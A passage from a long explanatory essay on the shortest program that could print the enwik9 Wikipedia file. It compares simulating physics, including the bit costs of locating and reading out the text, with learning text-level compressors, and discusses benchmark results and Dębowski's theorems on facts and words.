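Another proposal would remove the noise bits altogether. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) describes a universe in which an algorithm computes each state from the previous state and noise from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random. If our universe works like this and has a simple starting state, its whole history again has a short description, and the few-kilobyte figure still holds. Hutter adds that anyone who found the generator could then predict every quantum event that now seems random.

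A pseudorandom generator shortens the program only if it is the one that nature uses. Suppose quantum events are truly random, but a programmer adds a generator anyway and tries one seed (the number that starts the generator) after another until the simulated people write enwik9. If the text has probability P, the search takes about 1/P attempts, and writing down the successful seed takes about log₂(1/P) bits, as many as the noise bits it replaces.

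Schmidhuber predicts undiscovered patterns in the decay times of neutrons and in the spins of entangled particles, which are particles whose measured properties remain correlated at a distance. He suggests that evidence may be lacking mainly because nobody has looked systematically. But he also explains that a search could fail because the generator's output could look as patternless as the digits of π. Incomplete data can hide even a trivial pattern. For example, few people would recognize the sequence of whole numbers from 1 to 100 if they saw only 7, 19, 54 and 57. There is no known limit on how long a search might take, and the program might even prevent its inhabitants from discovering the generator.

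This makes the proposal very hard to refute, and the main argument for it is that the universe would have a shorter description if it were true. That argument is weak because the length of the description is what is in dispute. But an ideal predictor would not have to decide in advance whether the proposal is true. If the generator added 10,000 bits to a program, that program would be at a disadvantage to the probabilistic one until the text contained more than 10,000 noise bits, and would then overtake it.

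### What Bell experiments exclude

The best-known objection to hidden causes behind quantum events is Bell's theorem. In a Bell experiment, two distant experimenters each receive one of two entangled particles, choose between two measurements, and get one of two results. John Bell showed in 1964 that the correlations between the results can't exceed a certain limit if each result depends only on local circumstances and the choice of measurements is statistically independent of any hidden properties of the particles. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above the limit, and experiments have found them.

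So a deterministic mechanism has to violate one of the conditions. Schmidhuber allows for violating the first, since the patterns he predicts may connect distant places. A program that computes a universe can easily make such connections, because it has the whole state in memory and can use any part of it to compute any other. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, also has influences at a distance. But it still needs the noise bits, because it replaces chance events with random initial conditions. The program would have to record whatever detail of those conditions affected the text.

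Theories that violate the second condition are called superdeterministic. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) explains that in such a theory random sampling doesn't give representative samples. Physicists disagree about whether superdeterminism is a serious option, and *The Last Loophole in Bell's Theorem?* (2024) criticizes the case for it. A pseudorandom universe doesn't have to be superdeterministic. Its program determines which measurements Alice chooses, but with a good generator her choices can be statistically unrelated to the particles, much as the digits of π appear to be unrelated to those of √2.

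A newer objection applies specifically to computable mechanisms. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) proves that Alice and Bob could use such a mechanism to send messages by following a prearranged schedule that mixes two kinds of rounds in a hard-to-predict order.

1. In a learning round, both make measurements that they agreed on beforehand. Bob goes through all programs that run within a certain time limit and keeps the first one that reproduces his results so far.
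2. In a signaling round, Alice's choice of measurement is one bit of her message. Bob uses his current program to find a measurement whose result depends on her choice, makes that measurement and works out the bit from the result.

After a finite number of rounds Bob's program is correct, though he can't tell when this has happened. If Bob and the sender are far enough apart, the message reaches him before light could have carried it. Since no one has observed signals faster than light, Bendersky and colleagues conclude that some physical processes are truly unpredictable.

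The proof assumes that Bob knows a limit on the mechanism's running time and that the mechanism cannot predict the schedule within that limit. Bendersky and colleagues defend the limit by citing a physical bound on how many operations per second a given mass can perform. That bound applies to computers inside the universe, but a program that computes the whole universe also computes Alice, Bob and their schedule, so there is no reason to assume that the schedule is too hard for it. Bob's search would also be hopeless in practice, since he might have to try 2²⁰⁰ programs to find a generator with an unknown 200-bit seed. The absence of faster-than-light messages is therefore only weak evidence against Schmidhuber's generator.

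Other results of this type have a similar gap. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) proves that the results of certain quantum measurements are uncomputable if nobody can use them to signal and the choices of measurement are incompressible. In Schmidhuber's universe the choices are compressible, because the same short program produces them. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) finds that no computable method of choosing measurements is good enough for a proper Bell test. So a Bell experiment can show that its results are truly random only if the experimenters already have a truly random way to choose their measurements.

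## Finding the text in the simulated universe and reading it out

The laws, the starting state and the noise bits determine one complete history, and enwik9 is a tiny part of it. To print only that part, the program needs an index, which gives the text's location in the universe, and a bridge rule, which turns the physical state at that location into characters. The few-kilobyte estimate included about 100 bits for the index and about 10,000 for interpreting and printing the text.

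Hutter uses one program, s, both to find the text and to read it out, and keeps it separate from the program q that computes the universe. He uses a video camera as the observer to avoid having to model a human. The program s takes the universe computed by q as input and outputs the camera's recording, so it has to contain the camera's position, its orientation and everything about how it turns light into data. Some such program must exist in a computable universe because the camera's recording is itself a computable process, but this doesn't show that a short one exists.

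### Counting the bits of the index

Hutter's count works down from stars to people.

1. There are about 10²² stars now. The universe is 14 billion years old and an average star lasts perhaps 5 billion, so about three times as many have ever existed. If the program sorts them by date of birth, the Sun's place in the list takes log₂(3 × 10²²), or about 75 bits.
2. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits.
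3. Picking one person from 7 billion takes 33 bits.

The total is 111 bits, and errors in the inputs hardly change it. A thousand times as many stars would add only 10 bits. The count uses the 7 billion people alive at one time, so it assumes the date is known. Picking one person from the hundred billion or so who have ever lived would take only 37 bits and no date.

The larger omission is that a simulation outputs physical states, with no list of stars, so the program must contain a test for what counts as a star and when one is born. On average about 70,000 stars have formed per second, and each takes a very long time to form, so the Sun's place in the list depends on exactly which moment counts as its birth. Any exact rule will do, however arbitrary, because the Sun's number is about equally long under all of them. A loose test also works, since admitting a thousand times as many other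 objects makes the number only 10 bits longer. But even a loose test takes bits to write down, and a test for "person" in terms of field values would take far more than a test for "star".

Hutter says one could instead give the observer's coordinates in space and time, which would take more bits but still very few. The observable universe is about 9 × 10²⁶ meters across. Giving a position to the nearest centimeter takes 96 bits in each of three dimensions, and giving the time to the nearest second takes 59, for a total of about 350. That is 240 bits more than the list of stars, planets and people, but the list also requires working tests for all three kinds of object, which would hardly fit into 240 bits (30 bytes), so coordinates are probably the shorter index.

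Reading a disk requires placing and orienting a reading frame to within ten nanometers. This extra precision adds about 135 bits, which brings the index to just under 500. The program has the whole state of the universe in memory, so it can read the entire disk at one simulated instant and doesn't have to follow it as the Earth moves.

The universe may be much larger than its visible part, as models of cosmic inflation imply. If it were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as wide, the index would need another 3,300 bits for each dimension, bringing it to about 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte.

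Coordinates are useful only once the history is fixed. In a universe with chance, different histories put the galaxies in different places, and beforehand no location is more likely than another to hold the file. The program can instead read at the origin and use noise bits to select a history in which the file is there. If one position in 2³⁵⁰ holds such a file, this takes about 350 noise bits, the same as writing out the coordinates. Including the location in both the index and the noise bits would therefore count it twice.

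### From field values to characters

Suppose the program reads enwik9 from a hard disk. In the terms of ordinary physics, the text is several levels above the simulation.

1. The simulation holds the values of the fundamental fields at every point.
2. Stable patterns in those fields are atoms, and on the disk's surface the atoms form metal grains a few nanometers across.
3. The electron spins in a grain line up and magnetize it in one of two directions. A small region of grains stores one bit.
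4. The drive scrambles the file's bits before writing them and adds check bits, so the program has to undo this coding.
5. Eight bits make a byte, and one or more bytes make a character.

Some of these levels add no bits to the program. The magnetic field is already part of the simulation, so the program can average it over each small region and note its direction without identifying atoms. The last level adds none either, because enwik9 is by definition a string of bytes and needs no table of characters. The program still needs a formula for the average field, a few numbers for the spacing of the tracks and the size of the regions, and code that reverses the drive's scrambling. If the formula and the layout take a thousand bits each and the decoding takes several thousand, the total would be close to Hutter's 10,000. Those are guesses, but nothing in the list seems to need a million bits.

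Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI, sounds much less relaxed about this. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, she calls the translation from quantum fields to what a camera records "something monstrous". Physicists can leave this translation out when they praise a theory for its simplicity, but a program that predicts the camera's pixels has to include it.

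The underlying difficulty is that simple physics doesn't single out a particular camera or dataset. A program simulating a universe that runs on the rules of the Game of Life, for example, would need almost no extra code to print a 1 whenever it brings a cell to life, but the output would be a log of the updates, not the contents of any disk in the grid. A disk in that universe is an arbitrary-looking pattern of cells, probably drifting across the grid. The instructions for reading it aren't needed to run the rules, so including them makes the program longer.

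Kosoy and Hutter may disagree less than it seems. A bridge rule of 10,000 bits is large compared with laws that take 16,000, and it undermines the idea of a universe that follows from one elegant equation. But it is negligible compared with even the best compression of enwik9.

Two things could make the program longer. If the deepest laws don't describe fields, the program needs extra code to derive something like a magnetic field from whatever they do describe. The drive may also have stored the file in many scattered pieces, each needing its own address of about 30 bits. The program can avoid this by reading a copy of enwik9 that some drive wrote in a single piece, since any copy that has ever existed will do.

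The Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ points out that a compressor that gets some details wrong can always be made exact by adding a table of its errors. If the program misread one bit in a thousand from the simulated disk, this table would take about 90 million bits for enwik9. Real drives correct errors using their check bits, and the program could do the same with perhaps a few thousand extra bits. This would lengthen the bridge rule but make the whole program much shorter than it would be with the table.

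### Simple laws or a simple bridge rule

The bridge rule can also do some of the computation that the laws would otherwise do. For example, suppose the text is "abacabac" and continues in the same way forever. Two different toy worlds of colored tiles, each a cellular automaton like the Game of Life but smaller, could produce it.

In one world, a single tile can be white, gray or black, and the bridge rule prints a, b or c for these shades. White must sometimes change to gray and sometimes to black, so the law must depend on the tile's last two shades. In the other world, four tiles form a ring, with one black and the rest white. Each tile copies its left-hand neighbor at every step, so the black shade moves around the ring. The bridge rule prints a, b, a and c for its four positions, in that order.

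| | Single tile | Ring of four tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 9 combinations of two shades, 3 outcomes each: 14.3 bits | 8 combinations of a tile and its neighbors, 2 outcomes each: 8 bits |
| Starting state | two shades: 3.2 bits | four tiles: 4 bits |
| Bridge rule | one of 6 ways to match shades with letters: 2.6 bits | 4 positions, 3 letters each: 6.3 bits |
| Total | about 20 bits | about 18 bits |

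The ring has simpler physics than the single tile but needs a more complex bridge rule. Not counting the code that runs the tiles, the ring's program is slightly shorter overall. Both worlds produce the same letters forever, so no amount of text could show which one is real, and a predictor that weights programs by length gives the ring only about three times as much weight as the single tile.

The same example can be changed so that either the bridge rule or the law contains all the information about the text. If the ring has a billion tiles and the bridge rule lists a byte of enwik9 for each position of the black tile, the law still takes 8 bits, but the bridge rule contains the whole file. Counting only the law would leave out almost all of the program's length. If instead the tiles are characters and the law determines which character comes next, the bridge rule is trivial and the result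 is a text-level program. A physics program can be the shortest only if the combined length of the laws and the bridge rule is smallest somewhere between these extremes, where the laws contain no information about text and the bridge rule contains very little about the world.

### The writer, the keyboard or the file

Hutter's count ends with locating one person, which suits a theory of what somebody observes. A program that outputs text could read it from other places in the simulated universe, and these differ enormously in how many bits they add to the program.

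A writer's brain is the worst place to read the text from. Synapses differ between people, so a rule that turned one writer's nerve signals into words would probably fail on another's. A keyboard is much easier, because every press of the same key closes the same contact. But keystrokes don't always match the finished text. People delete, retype and paste in text from elsewhere, and in Wikipedia's early years a program generated roughly 30,000 articles on American towns from census tables.

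A program that extracted the text from its authors would also have to locate all of them. Suppose enwik9 consisted of a million separate contributions. For each one, the program would need about 33 bits to identify the person and 27 to specify the second at which the person submitted it, within the five years between Wikipedia's launch and the date of the file. That makes 60 million bits, not counting what the program needs to decode the keystrokes and put the contributions in order. A clever ordering would reduce this total, but not to anywhere near 500 bits.

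The physics program needs one location and one bridge rule to read out Wikipedia, because the finished file is already assembled on Wikipedia's servers. The simulation still has to include the people who wrote the articles, since the file wouldn't exist without them, but the program doesn't have to specify who or where they are. The physics program has this advantage for any large corpus that somebody has compiled and stored in one place, but not for "everything humans have ever written", which nobody has compiled.

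The choice of target matters more for prediction than for length. Enwik9 is the opening of a longer file, the complete copy of Wikipedia from that day. A program that points at the longer file will go on to print the next article. A program that points at a disk that stores only the first billion bytes will go on to print whatever comes next on the disk, such as a photograph. Both programs reproduce enwik9 and may be equally long. The ideal predictor gives weight to both, so its forecast of the next article depends partly on facts about storage unrelated to Wikipedia.

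### Pointers that search for the text

The program could describe the text and search for it instead of giving its location. Running time doesn't add to the program's length, so the program can try its reading frame at every position, time and orientation and check what it reads against the description.

A short test saves bits if the text passes it and very little else does. Consider the test "a billion bytes, more than half of them lower-case letters". English text passes. Only about a tenth of random bytes are lower-case letters, so practically no stretch of rock, gas or empty space will pass by accident. The test might take a hundred bits or so to write. If a billion stretches of the simulated history passed it, another 30 bits would pick out the right one, and the whole index would be well under 500 bits. In a universe with chance, this kind of search also has the advantage of finding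 the encyclopedia wherever it appears in a given history.

Using an arbitrary test to recognize the text saves no bits over storing its coordinates. Suppose the program stores a fingerprint of enwik9, a short number computed from the file, and prints the first stretch of data with the same fingerprint. Specifying a position and orientation takes just under 500 bits, so a fingerprint shorter than that will match unrelated data first. A fingerprint long enough to avoid false matches takes at least as many bits as the coordinates.

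The same arithmetic shows when a pointer merely stores the text. If the program searches all possible histories as well as all places, it must reject many more candidates, so the fingerprint must grow by about one bit for each noise bit. If it searches all strings, as the program that prints every string would have to, the fingerprint must be about as long as the file. The index is short in a single fixed history only because the physics has already ruled out nearly every billion-byte string.

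A location can also contain the text itself. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ notes that one could encode all of enwik9 in the binary digits of a single real number, which would add very little to a model's measured complexity under any statistical method that counts every number equally. A coordinate with eight billion binary digits could encode the text in a physics program in the same way. Counting every digit toward the program's length prevents the text from being left out of the total.

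### Kosoy's alternative to bridge rules

Kosoy thinks the need for a bridge rule is a sign that the ideal predictor is set up wrongly. Solomonoff's mixture measures simplicity relative to one stream of data, so a hypothesis can count as simple even if it is absurd as a description of the world.

Her example in Filan's interview is an AI whose camera somebody covers with a towel, turning all the pixels black. "All pixels black" is a very short condition to state about the camera's data, so a theory in which a physical constant changes whenever that condition holds needs only a few more bits than ordinary physics. No physicist would take this theory seriously, because a towel over one camera is a complicated event with no special importance in physical law. But for a predictor that receives only the camera's data, the theory is a plausible alternative until the towel has been on for a while.

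A program could print Wikipedia from the simulated disk until a certain rare word appears, then print only zeros. It would be longer than a program that always prints the text correctly by little more than the length of the word and the instruction to switch to zeros.

Kosoy developed a remedy with Alexander Appel in which hypotheses describe the universe from no one's point of view. The agent knows its own source code. It looks for places in each hypothetical universe where that code is running, and should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. The theory defines what it means for a universe to run a program by considering beliefs about physical states and program outputs together. Roughly, a universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. The theory is called "infra-Bayesian"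 because it uses whole sets of probability distributions, with the agent preparing for the worst one in the set.

Such an agent needs no separate rule for where it is or how its sensors work, because it has a search-based pointer that uses its own code as the search target. The agent doesn't have to specify this code, since it already is that code, but a program that prints enwik9 from scratch would have to include it, which would add to the program's length. Enwik9 also isn't an agent and has no code that receives the text as input. Kosoy's theory therefore addresses a different question, how an agent in the world should reason, and doesn't change the length of the shortest program.

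Kosoy's criticism also does little to weaken the mixture as a predictor of text. The bound on the mixture's losses implies that learning a 10,000-bit bridge rule adds at most 10,000 bits to its total loss over enwik9, and the towel hypotheses together can add no more than a fixed amount. Kosoy is concerned with agents that act, for which one confident mistake at the wrong moment could be irreversible. A bound on total loss doesn't rule out such a mistake. She is especially worried about Paul Christiano's suggestion that intelligent beings in some other simulated universe might arrange to be easier to read out than any real camera. She supposes, as an illustration, that this shortens the bridge rule by a hundred bits, which would multiply a hypothesis's weight by 2¹⁰⁰.

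### How far to trust the location costs

All these counts assume that the program stores the laws and the index separately, but the shortest program may not. The same bits might serve both purposes, for example if the string that encodes the laws also happened to be the coordinates of the text. The counts would still hold as upper bounds, since sharing bits can only make the program shorter. Sharing is also very unlikely to save much, because a 350-bit string written for another purpose has one chance in 2³⁵⁰ of being the right coordinates. The harder problem is that a tightly interwoven program might have no part identifiable as the simulated universe.

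A more serious doubt is that nobody knows which way of finding things is shortest. Suppose there were ten copies of enwik9 on ten disks, with one disk the oldest, one the largest, one nearest the North Pole, and one in a building next to a radio telescope. Some copy would take the fewest bits to find, but which one depends on details of the reference machine and the shortest search rule that no one can work out. People who apply the universal prior to such questions tend to pick a rule that comes to mind, such as sampling points in space, and then report what follows from it. The same objection applies to Hutter's list of stars, planets and people, and to the coordinates.

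The complaint matters little for the length of the program. Any rule that works gives an upper bound on that length, and a program that only has to print the text can use any of ten identical copies. In the mixture, the copies' weights add up. If a million copies each take the same number of bits to locate, the text gets a million times the weight it would get from one copy, which is equivalent to shortening its program by about 20 bits.

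The objection has more force when the prior is supposed to tell people where they are. Suppose a million identical people are in identical rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and the shortest program finds a person by room number. The number 1 takes one binary digit and 1,000,000 takes twenty, so the person in room 1 gets about half a million times the weight of the person in the last room. If they all trusted the prior, they would bet heavily on low numbers, and most of them would lose. Some inequality is unavoidable with infinitely many rooms, because they can't all have the same positive probability. But that doesn't explain why a million rooms should be so unequal, and I can't see a good reason why a person's weight should depend on their room number.

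The physics program's total length already includes the difficulty of locating a disk or a person in the simulated universe. The simplest instructions for reading something out of a universe would presumably pick a single particle or a random patch of space and print noise. Almost all short read-out rules do print noise, and those programs are ruled out as soon as their output differs from enwik9. The index and the bridge rule are long because so few rules produce the text, so treating this difficulty as a further objection to the physics program would count the same length twice.

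## Programs that compress text without simulating physics

A text-level program doesn't search a universe for the text, so it needs no index or bridge rule. It can use only its own code and the text it has already processed. Mahoney's benchmark ranks more than 200 compressors by the combined size of the compressed enwik9 file and the decompression program. The results show roughly how many bits a compressor can save by exploiting each kind of regularity. The uncompressed file takes 8 bits per character, counting each byte as one character.

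### From stored text to people and places

The most basic program contains the whole file and prints it. Gzip, a common compression tool, stores less by replacing a string of characters that repeats a recent one with a short pointer to the earlier copy. Gzip uses 2.58 bits per character in Mahoney's ranking as of March 2026.

Other programs count characters. One that uses only the frequency of each character needs about 5.2 bits per character. Using the previous character as context reduces this to 3.7 bits, and using the previous two reduces it to 2.9. Longer contexts predict better, but most long strings have never occurred before. Prediction by partial matching (PPM) therefore uses the counts for the longest context that has occurred before, and falls back to shorter ones when necessary. A PPM program called ppmd reaches 1.47 bits per character without a dictionary or grammar rules.

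Capturing grammar and topic usually requires a mixture of many predictors. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) says the compressor cmix combines more than 2,000 such models with a neural network. *fx2-cmix*, a relative of cmix that holds the Hutter Prize record, adds natural language processing. It also reorders the articles before compressing them, because an article about a chess player is easier to predict right after another article about chess.

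It isn't clear how much of this is knowledge of language. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the record compressors learn syntax, semantics or just formatting, and suspects that recent entries fit enwik9 too closely. About a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup. In *What Hutter Prize winning entries reveal about descriptive complexity*, Rhatushnyak, who won the prize four times, compares the levels of description in compressors with the levels of matter, where quarks make up larger particles. But the compressors' levels are levels of text, such as letters and words, and none corresponds to a level of matter.

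The Hutter Prize FAQ uses a passage about HTML and XML documents, with twelve words missing, to show when factual knowledge helps predict text. Matching patterns is enough to guess that "HTML" and "XML" fill the two gaps before "documents". A reader who knows English can supply "represented" after "can be", and one who can count will see that the passage lists two types of reference. Only someone who knows markup languages is likely to supply "SGML". A program could make even this last guess without modeling anything outside the text, by storing the fact as an association between "SGML" and the words around it.

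An intermediate program would instead represent the things that the text describes. Suppose a text gives the distance between every pair of 1,000 towns. Each distance takes about 14 bits to the nearest kilometer, so a list of all 499,500 would take about 7 million bits. A program could store each town's position on the globe to the nearest square kilometer in 29 bits, or 29,000 bits for all the towns, and compute every distance with a short formula. Storing a town's position saves bits once the text gives about three distances from it to places whose positions the program already has.

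Such a program stores a map but does not simulate atoms. It could also store people's birth and death dates, work out their ages, and give a very low probability to a sentence in which someone wins an election after dying. The leading compressors have no explicit table of this kind. Finding out whether trained neural networks build something like it on their own requires experiments on those networks.

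### Learning without storing what was learned

Online coding removes the need to store most of the information a program uses to predict English. The program starts with almost no information about the language and learns from the text while compressing it.

Suppose a text contains only a's and b's, and the program predicts that the next character is an "a" with probability (number of a's so far + 1)/(number of characters so far + 2). If the text is all a's, the successive probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product for n characters is 1/(n + 1). Encoding a thousand a's therefore takes log₂ 1,001 bits, or about 10. The program did not start with the rule "always a", and learning it took only those 10 bits.

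The same procedure works with a neural network:

1. The program sets up an untrained network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are all zero or come from a pseudorandom generator.
2. The network gives a probability to each possible next symbol.
3. An arithmetic coder uses these probabilities to encode the symbol that actually comes next.
4. A training step changes the weights so that the network would have given this symbol a higher probability.
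5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the text ends.

The decompressor begins with the same untrained network, so it makes the same first prediction and can decode the first symbol. It then performs the same training step, so its weights match the compressor's at every point and the archive doesn't have to contain them. Both computers must round every number identically, because a tiny difference would soon change the predictions and corrupt the output. *cmix-obias*, a recent Hutter Prize submission, includes a test of how the processor rounds reciprocals.

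*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a compressor built on a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network has 163 million weights, which at two bytes each would fill 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole compressed file. All twelve of its layers start as copies of two layers from a smaller network already trained on text. The smaller network's 34 million weights are stored in 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit per weight. This counts toward the total size, so including the smaller network helps only if it saves more than 4.33 megabytes elsewhere.

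The learning code can be very short. The decompressor for the program zpaq is 4,760 bytes, or about 38,000 bits, and zpaq compresses enwik9 to 1.14 bits per character. The fixed part of a text-level program can therefore be of the same order of magnitude as the 26,100 bits estimated for the physics program. The physics program can't be the shortest merely because its laws are shorter than a grammar of English, since the text-level program doesn't have to contain a grammar.

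The learner predicts poorly at the beginning of the text, which offsets part of its saving in fixed size. The neural compressor nncp uses 1.19 bits per character on the first 100 million characters of enwik9. If it does equally well on them when compressing the whole file, its result for that file implies about 0.82 bits per character for the other 900 million. Some of the drop probably comes from easier material, such as the machine-written articles about American towns. Tacconelli reports a similar contrast for cmix, which uses 1.63 bits per character on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a text of only 152,000 characters, and about 0.86 on enwik9.

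### How few bits enwik9 takes

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the predictability of English by showing people a passage and having them guess the next letter until they were right. He recorded the number of guesses for each letter. A perfect copy of the guesser could reconstruct the text from these numbers, so they carry the same information as the text. Their frequencies gave a lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character and an upper estimate of 1.3, or 75 to about 163 megabytes for a billion characters.

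The comparison with enwik9 is rough because Shannon's alphabet had only 26 letters and a space, and enwik9 contains a lot of markup. The lower figure is based on how well people predict text, so it isn't a limit for machines. According to the Hutter Prize FAQ, sufficiently capable machines should do better.

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page lists fx2-cmix as the record holder, with a total of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.886 bits per character. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll submitted it in September 2024. Under the prize rules, this total includes both the compressor and a self-extracting archive, and entries cannot use outside data or graphics processors.

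Mahoney's benchmark has no hardware limits, and its results are better. In March 2026, nncp led with 107,261,318 bytes. By October, tufazip had reached 105,388,353 bytes, including its decoder and pretrained weights. Compression takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors, and decompression takes about another week. According to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026), a dozen hybrid compressors could beat that size by late November, though none relies on a neural network alone.

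| Program | Text | Bits per character | Does this include the model's size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fx2-cmix | enwik9 | 0.886 | Yes |
| cmix | enwik9 | 0.866 | Yes |
| nncp | enwik9 | 0.858 | Yes |
| tufazip | enwik9 | 0.843 | Yes |
| ts_zip | enwik9 | 1.084 | No |
| Nacrith | first tenth of enwik9 | 0.939 | No |
| Nacrith | a newer document | 0.723 | No |

Nacrith and ts_zip use language models that other people had already trained on other text. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the code length from such a model applies only if the recipient already has the model. Nacrith's model takes up about 500 megabytes, five times the size of the uncompressed text in the sixth row, so counting it in full would make the compressed version much longer than the original.

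*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates how much text a larger model must compress to make up for its own size. A model that takes up an extra terabyte and saves 0.01 bits per character needs about 800 terabytes of text. The essay gives this as a reason to change the prize, because counting the model's size shuts out the methods by which AI now improves. But the model's size has to count when measuring the shortest program that prints one particular file.

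Results that don't count the model's size measure how many bits a text adds for someone who already knows English and a good deal about the world. Nacrith reached 0.723 bits per character on a document that appeared after the model's training had ended, so the model can't have memorized it. Its 0.918 on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* may reflect memorization, because the book was very probably in the training data.

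A pretrained model doesn't always compress text better. ts_zip has 169 million weights, about as many as tufazip's network, but it needs more bits than tufazip to encode enwik9, even when its weights aren't counted. Other differences between the networks could contribute to this result, but it suggests that learning from the encyclopedia itself helps compression a lot.

### What a learner pays for a fact

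Suppose an article gives 1887 as the year a town was founded. If the program assigns about equal probability to 200 years, encoding the date takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A later article on a railway mentions the founding date again. A program that uses the first passage to give 1887 a probability of 0.9 needs only 0.15 bits for it, instead of the 7.6 bits it would need without that passage.

To make the connection, the program also has to encode the rule that Wikipedia's articles mostly agree about dates. That takes bits too, but the same rule then applies to every town. None of this helps with a fact that occurs only once and has no bearing on anything else in the text. The program needs the same 7.6 bits whether it treats 1887 as a date in a town's history or as four digits that often follow the word "founded".

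*Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (Dębowski, 2017) describes a simple model of a text full of facts, called the Santa Fe process. It starts with an endless numbered list of yes-or-no questions, and a coin toss settles each answer before the text begins. Each statement in the text gives a question's number, k, and its answer. Question k comes up with probability proportional to 1/k^α, where α is greater than 1, so low-numbered questions come up far more often than high-numbered ones.

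With α = 2, a text of a million statements covers about 1,400 different questions, and a hundred times as much text covers only ten times as many questions. An online learner needs one bit for the answer the first time a question comes up and none after that, so the million answers take about 1,400 bits. Encoding the question numbers takes many more. The learner never finishes, because some questions have always yet to come up, but new answers make up an ever smaller share of the text.

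### Hilberg's hypothesis and the theorem about facts and words

Real language may behave in a similar way. Let H(n) be the number of bits needed for n characters of text, and take two neighboring passages of n characters each. Their mutual information is the number of bits saved by compressing them together:

I(n) = 2H(n) − H(2n).

If a program needed r bits per character and had nothing to learn, H(n) would be rn and the mutual information would be zero. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured from Shannon's data that the information in a text grows as a power of its length. In a later form of the hypothesis, it is the mutual information that grows roughly like n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. For example, if

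H(n) = rn + cn^β,

then I(n) = c(2 − 2^β)n^β. The term rn is for what stays unpredictable however much the program has read, and cn^β is the additional cost of learning. Divided by n, this cost approaches zero, but the total grows without limit.

A program that chooses each character by looking only at the last k characters could not generate such a text. There are finitely many contexts of that length, and once a learner knows how often each character follows each one, it has nothing left to learn. The mutual information therefore grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

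Dębowski's theorem connects this growth with facts and words. Both terms have technical meanings:

- A fact is one digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones that no program can compress by more than a constant. A fixed procedure has to be able to read the digits off the text. The number of facts in a text is the largest number m for which the procedure gets all of the first m digits right.
- A word is any string of a certain length that occurs in the text, and the theorem counts different words only. The length is the one at which PPM contexts compress the text best, so these words needn't be words of English.

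The theorem assumes a finite alphabet and a stationary source, whose statistics don't change over time. If, on average, the number of facts grows like n^a, the mutual information like n^b, and the number of different words plus the PPM context length like n^c, then a ≤ b ≤ c.

The first inequality holds because two long passages from the same source both reveal the early facts. A program that compresses them together needs bits for those facts only once, so those bits are part of the passages' mutual information. The second holds because PPM records only how often each character follows each context. A table of these counts can't carry much more information from one passage to the next than the number of different words allows. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) reviews earlier theorems that connect the same three quantities, with a different definition of words.

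Dębowski tested the word count on 35 plays by Shakespeare. The number of different words in this sense appeared to grow in steps, as a power of the length of the text. The growth disappeared when Dębowski shuffled the text of the plays at random, character by character. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (2022) cites estimates that both the mutual information and the number of different words grow roughly like n^0.8, where n is the length of the text. At that rate, a text ten times as long has about six times as many different words.

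This is good evidence that no model with a short, fixed memory fully describes English. The evidence about facts is much weaker, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on how many there are. Dębowski describes an artificial source whose mutual information grows as a power of n although the number of facts doesn't. He calls the step from many words to many facts a weak inductive inference that no amount of such data could turn into a proof. The theorem also concerns growth as texts lengthen without limit, so it can't be used to estimate the number of facts in one encyclopedia.

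If a short physics program without chance events computed everything that anyone ever writes, two passages could never share more information than the length of that program plus the few bits needed to locate them. The supply of independent facts would run out after a few kilobytes. If the laws of physics do involve chance, new events can keep supplying new facts. PPM would find new words at the same rate in both cases, because it can't detect the short program, just as it can't detect that the digits of π follow a rule. So the growth in the number of words it finds in Shakespeare's plays is consistent with either case.

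### Facts of physics, mathematics and history

Whether the learner is at a disadvantage to the physics program depends on where the facts in the text come from. Some facts, such as melting points and the colors of light that hot gases give off, follow from the laws of physics. The physics program needs no bits for these beyond the laws themselves, while the learner needs extra bits for each value the first time it appears.

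The physical properties of substances probably take up few bits in total. Suppose enwik9 gives ten properties for each of 5,000 substances, to four digits. At 13 bits per value, they would take 650,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the 843 million in tufazip's result. A text-level program could also avoid many of these bits without simulating a universe. It could contain the equation for electrons in atoms and molecules, use it to calculate properties as they come up, and leave out how the world began. Some entries in a chemical table also aren't purely physical. For example, chlorine's atomic weight of 35.45 is an average over the two kinds of chlorine atom in the proportions found on Earth.

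Mathematical truths don't favor the physics program. A routine that computes the digits of π fits into a couple of hundred characters of code, and any kind of program can include it. Nncp or tufazip would probably miss the pattern and use bits to encode every digit, but this is a weakness of those particular learners. The universal prior contains text-level programs with a routine for π. Each has less weight than a similar program without the routine, but only until the digits appear in the text.

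Historical accidents include the names of towns, the winners of close elections, and most English vocabulary, since nothing in physics or mathematics makes "dog" the word for a dog. If chance events decided them, every program needs extra bits to specify them. The physics program stores these bits as noise, an intermediate program as table entries, and a text-level program where the name or date first appears. If chance played no part, only a program that computes the actual history can produce these accidents without extra bits.

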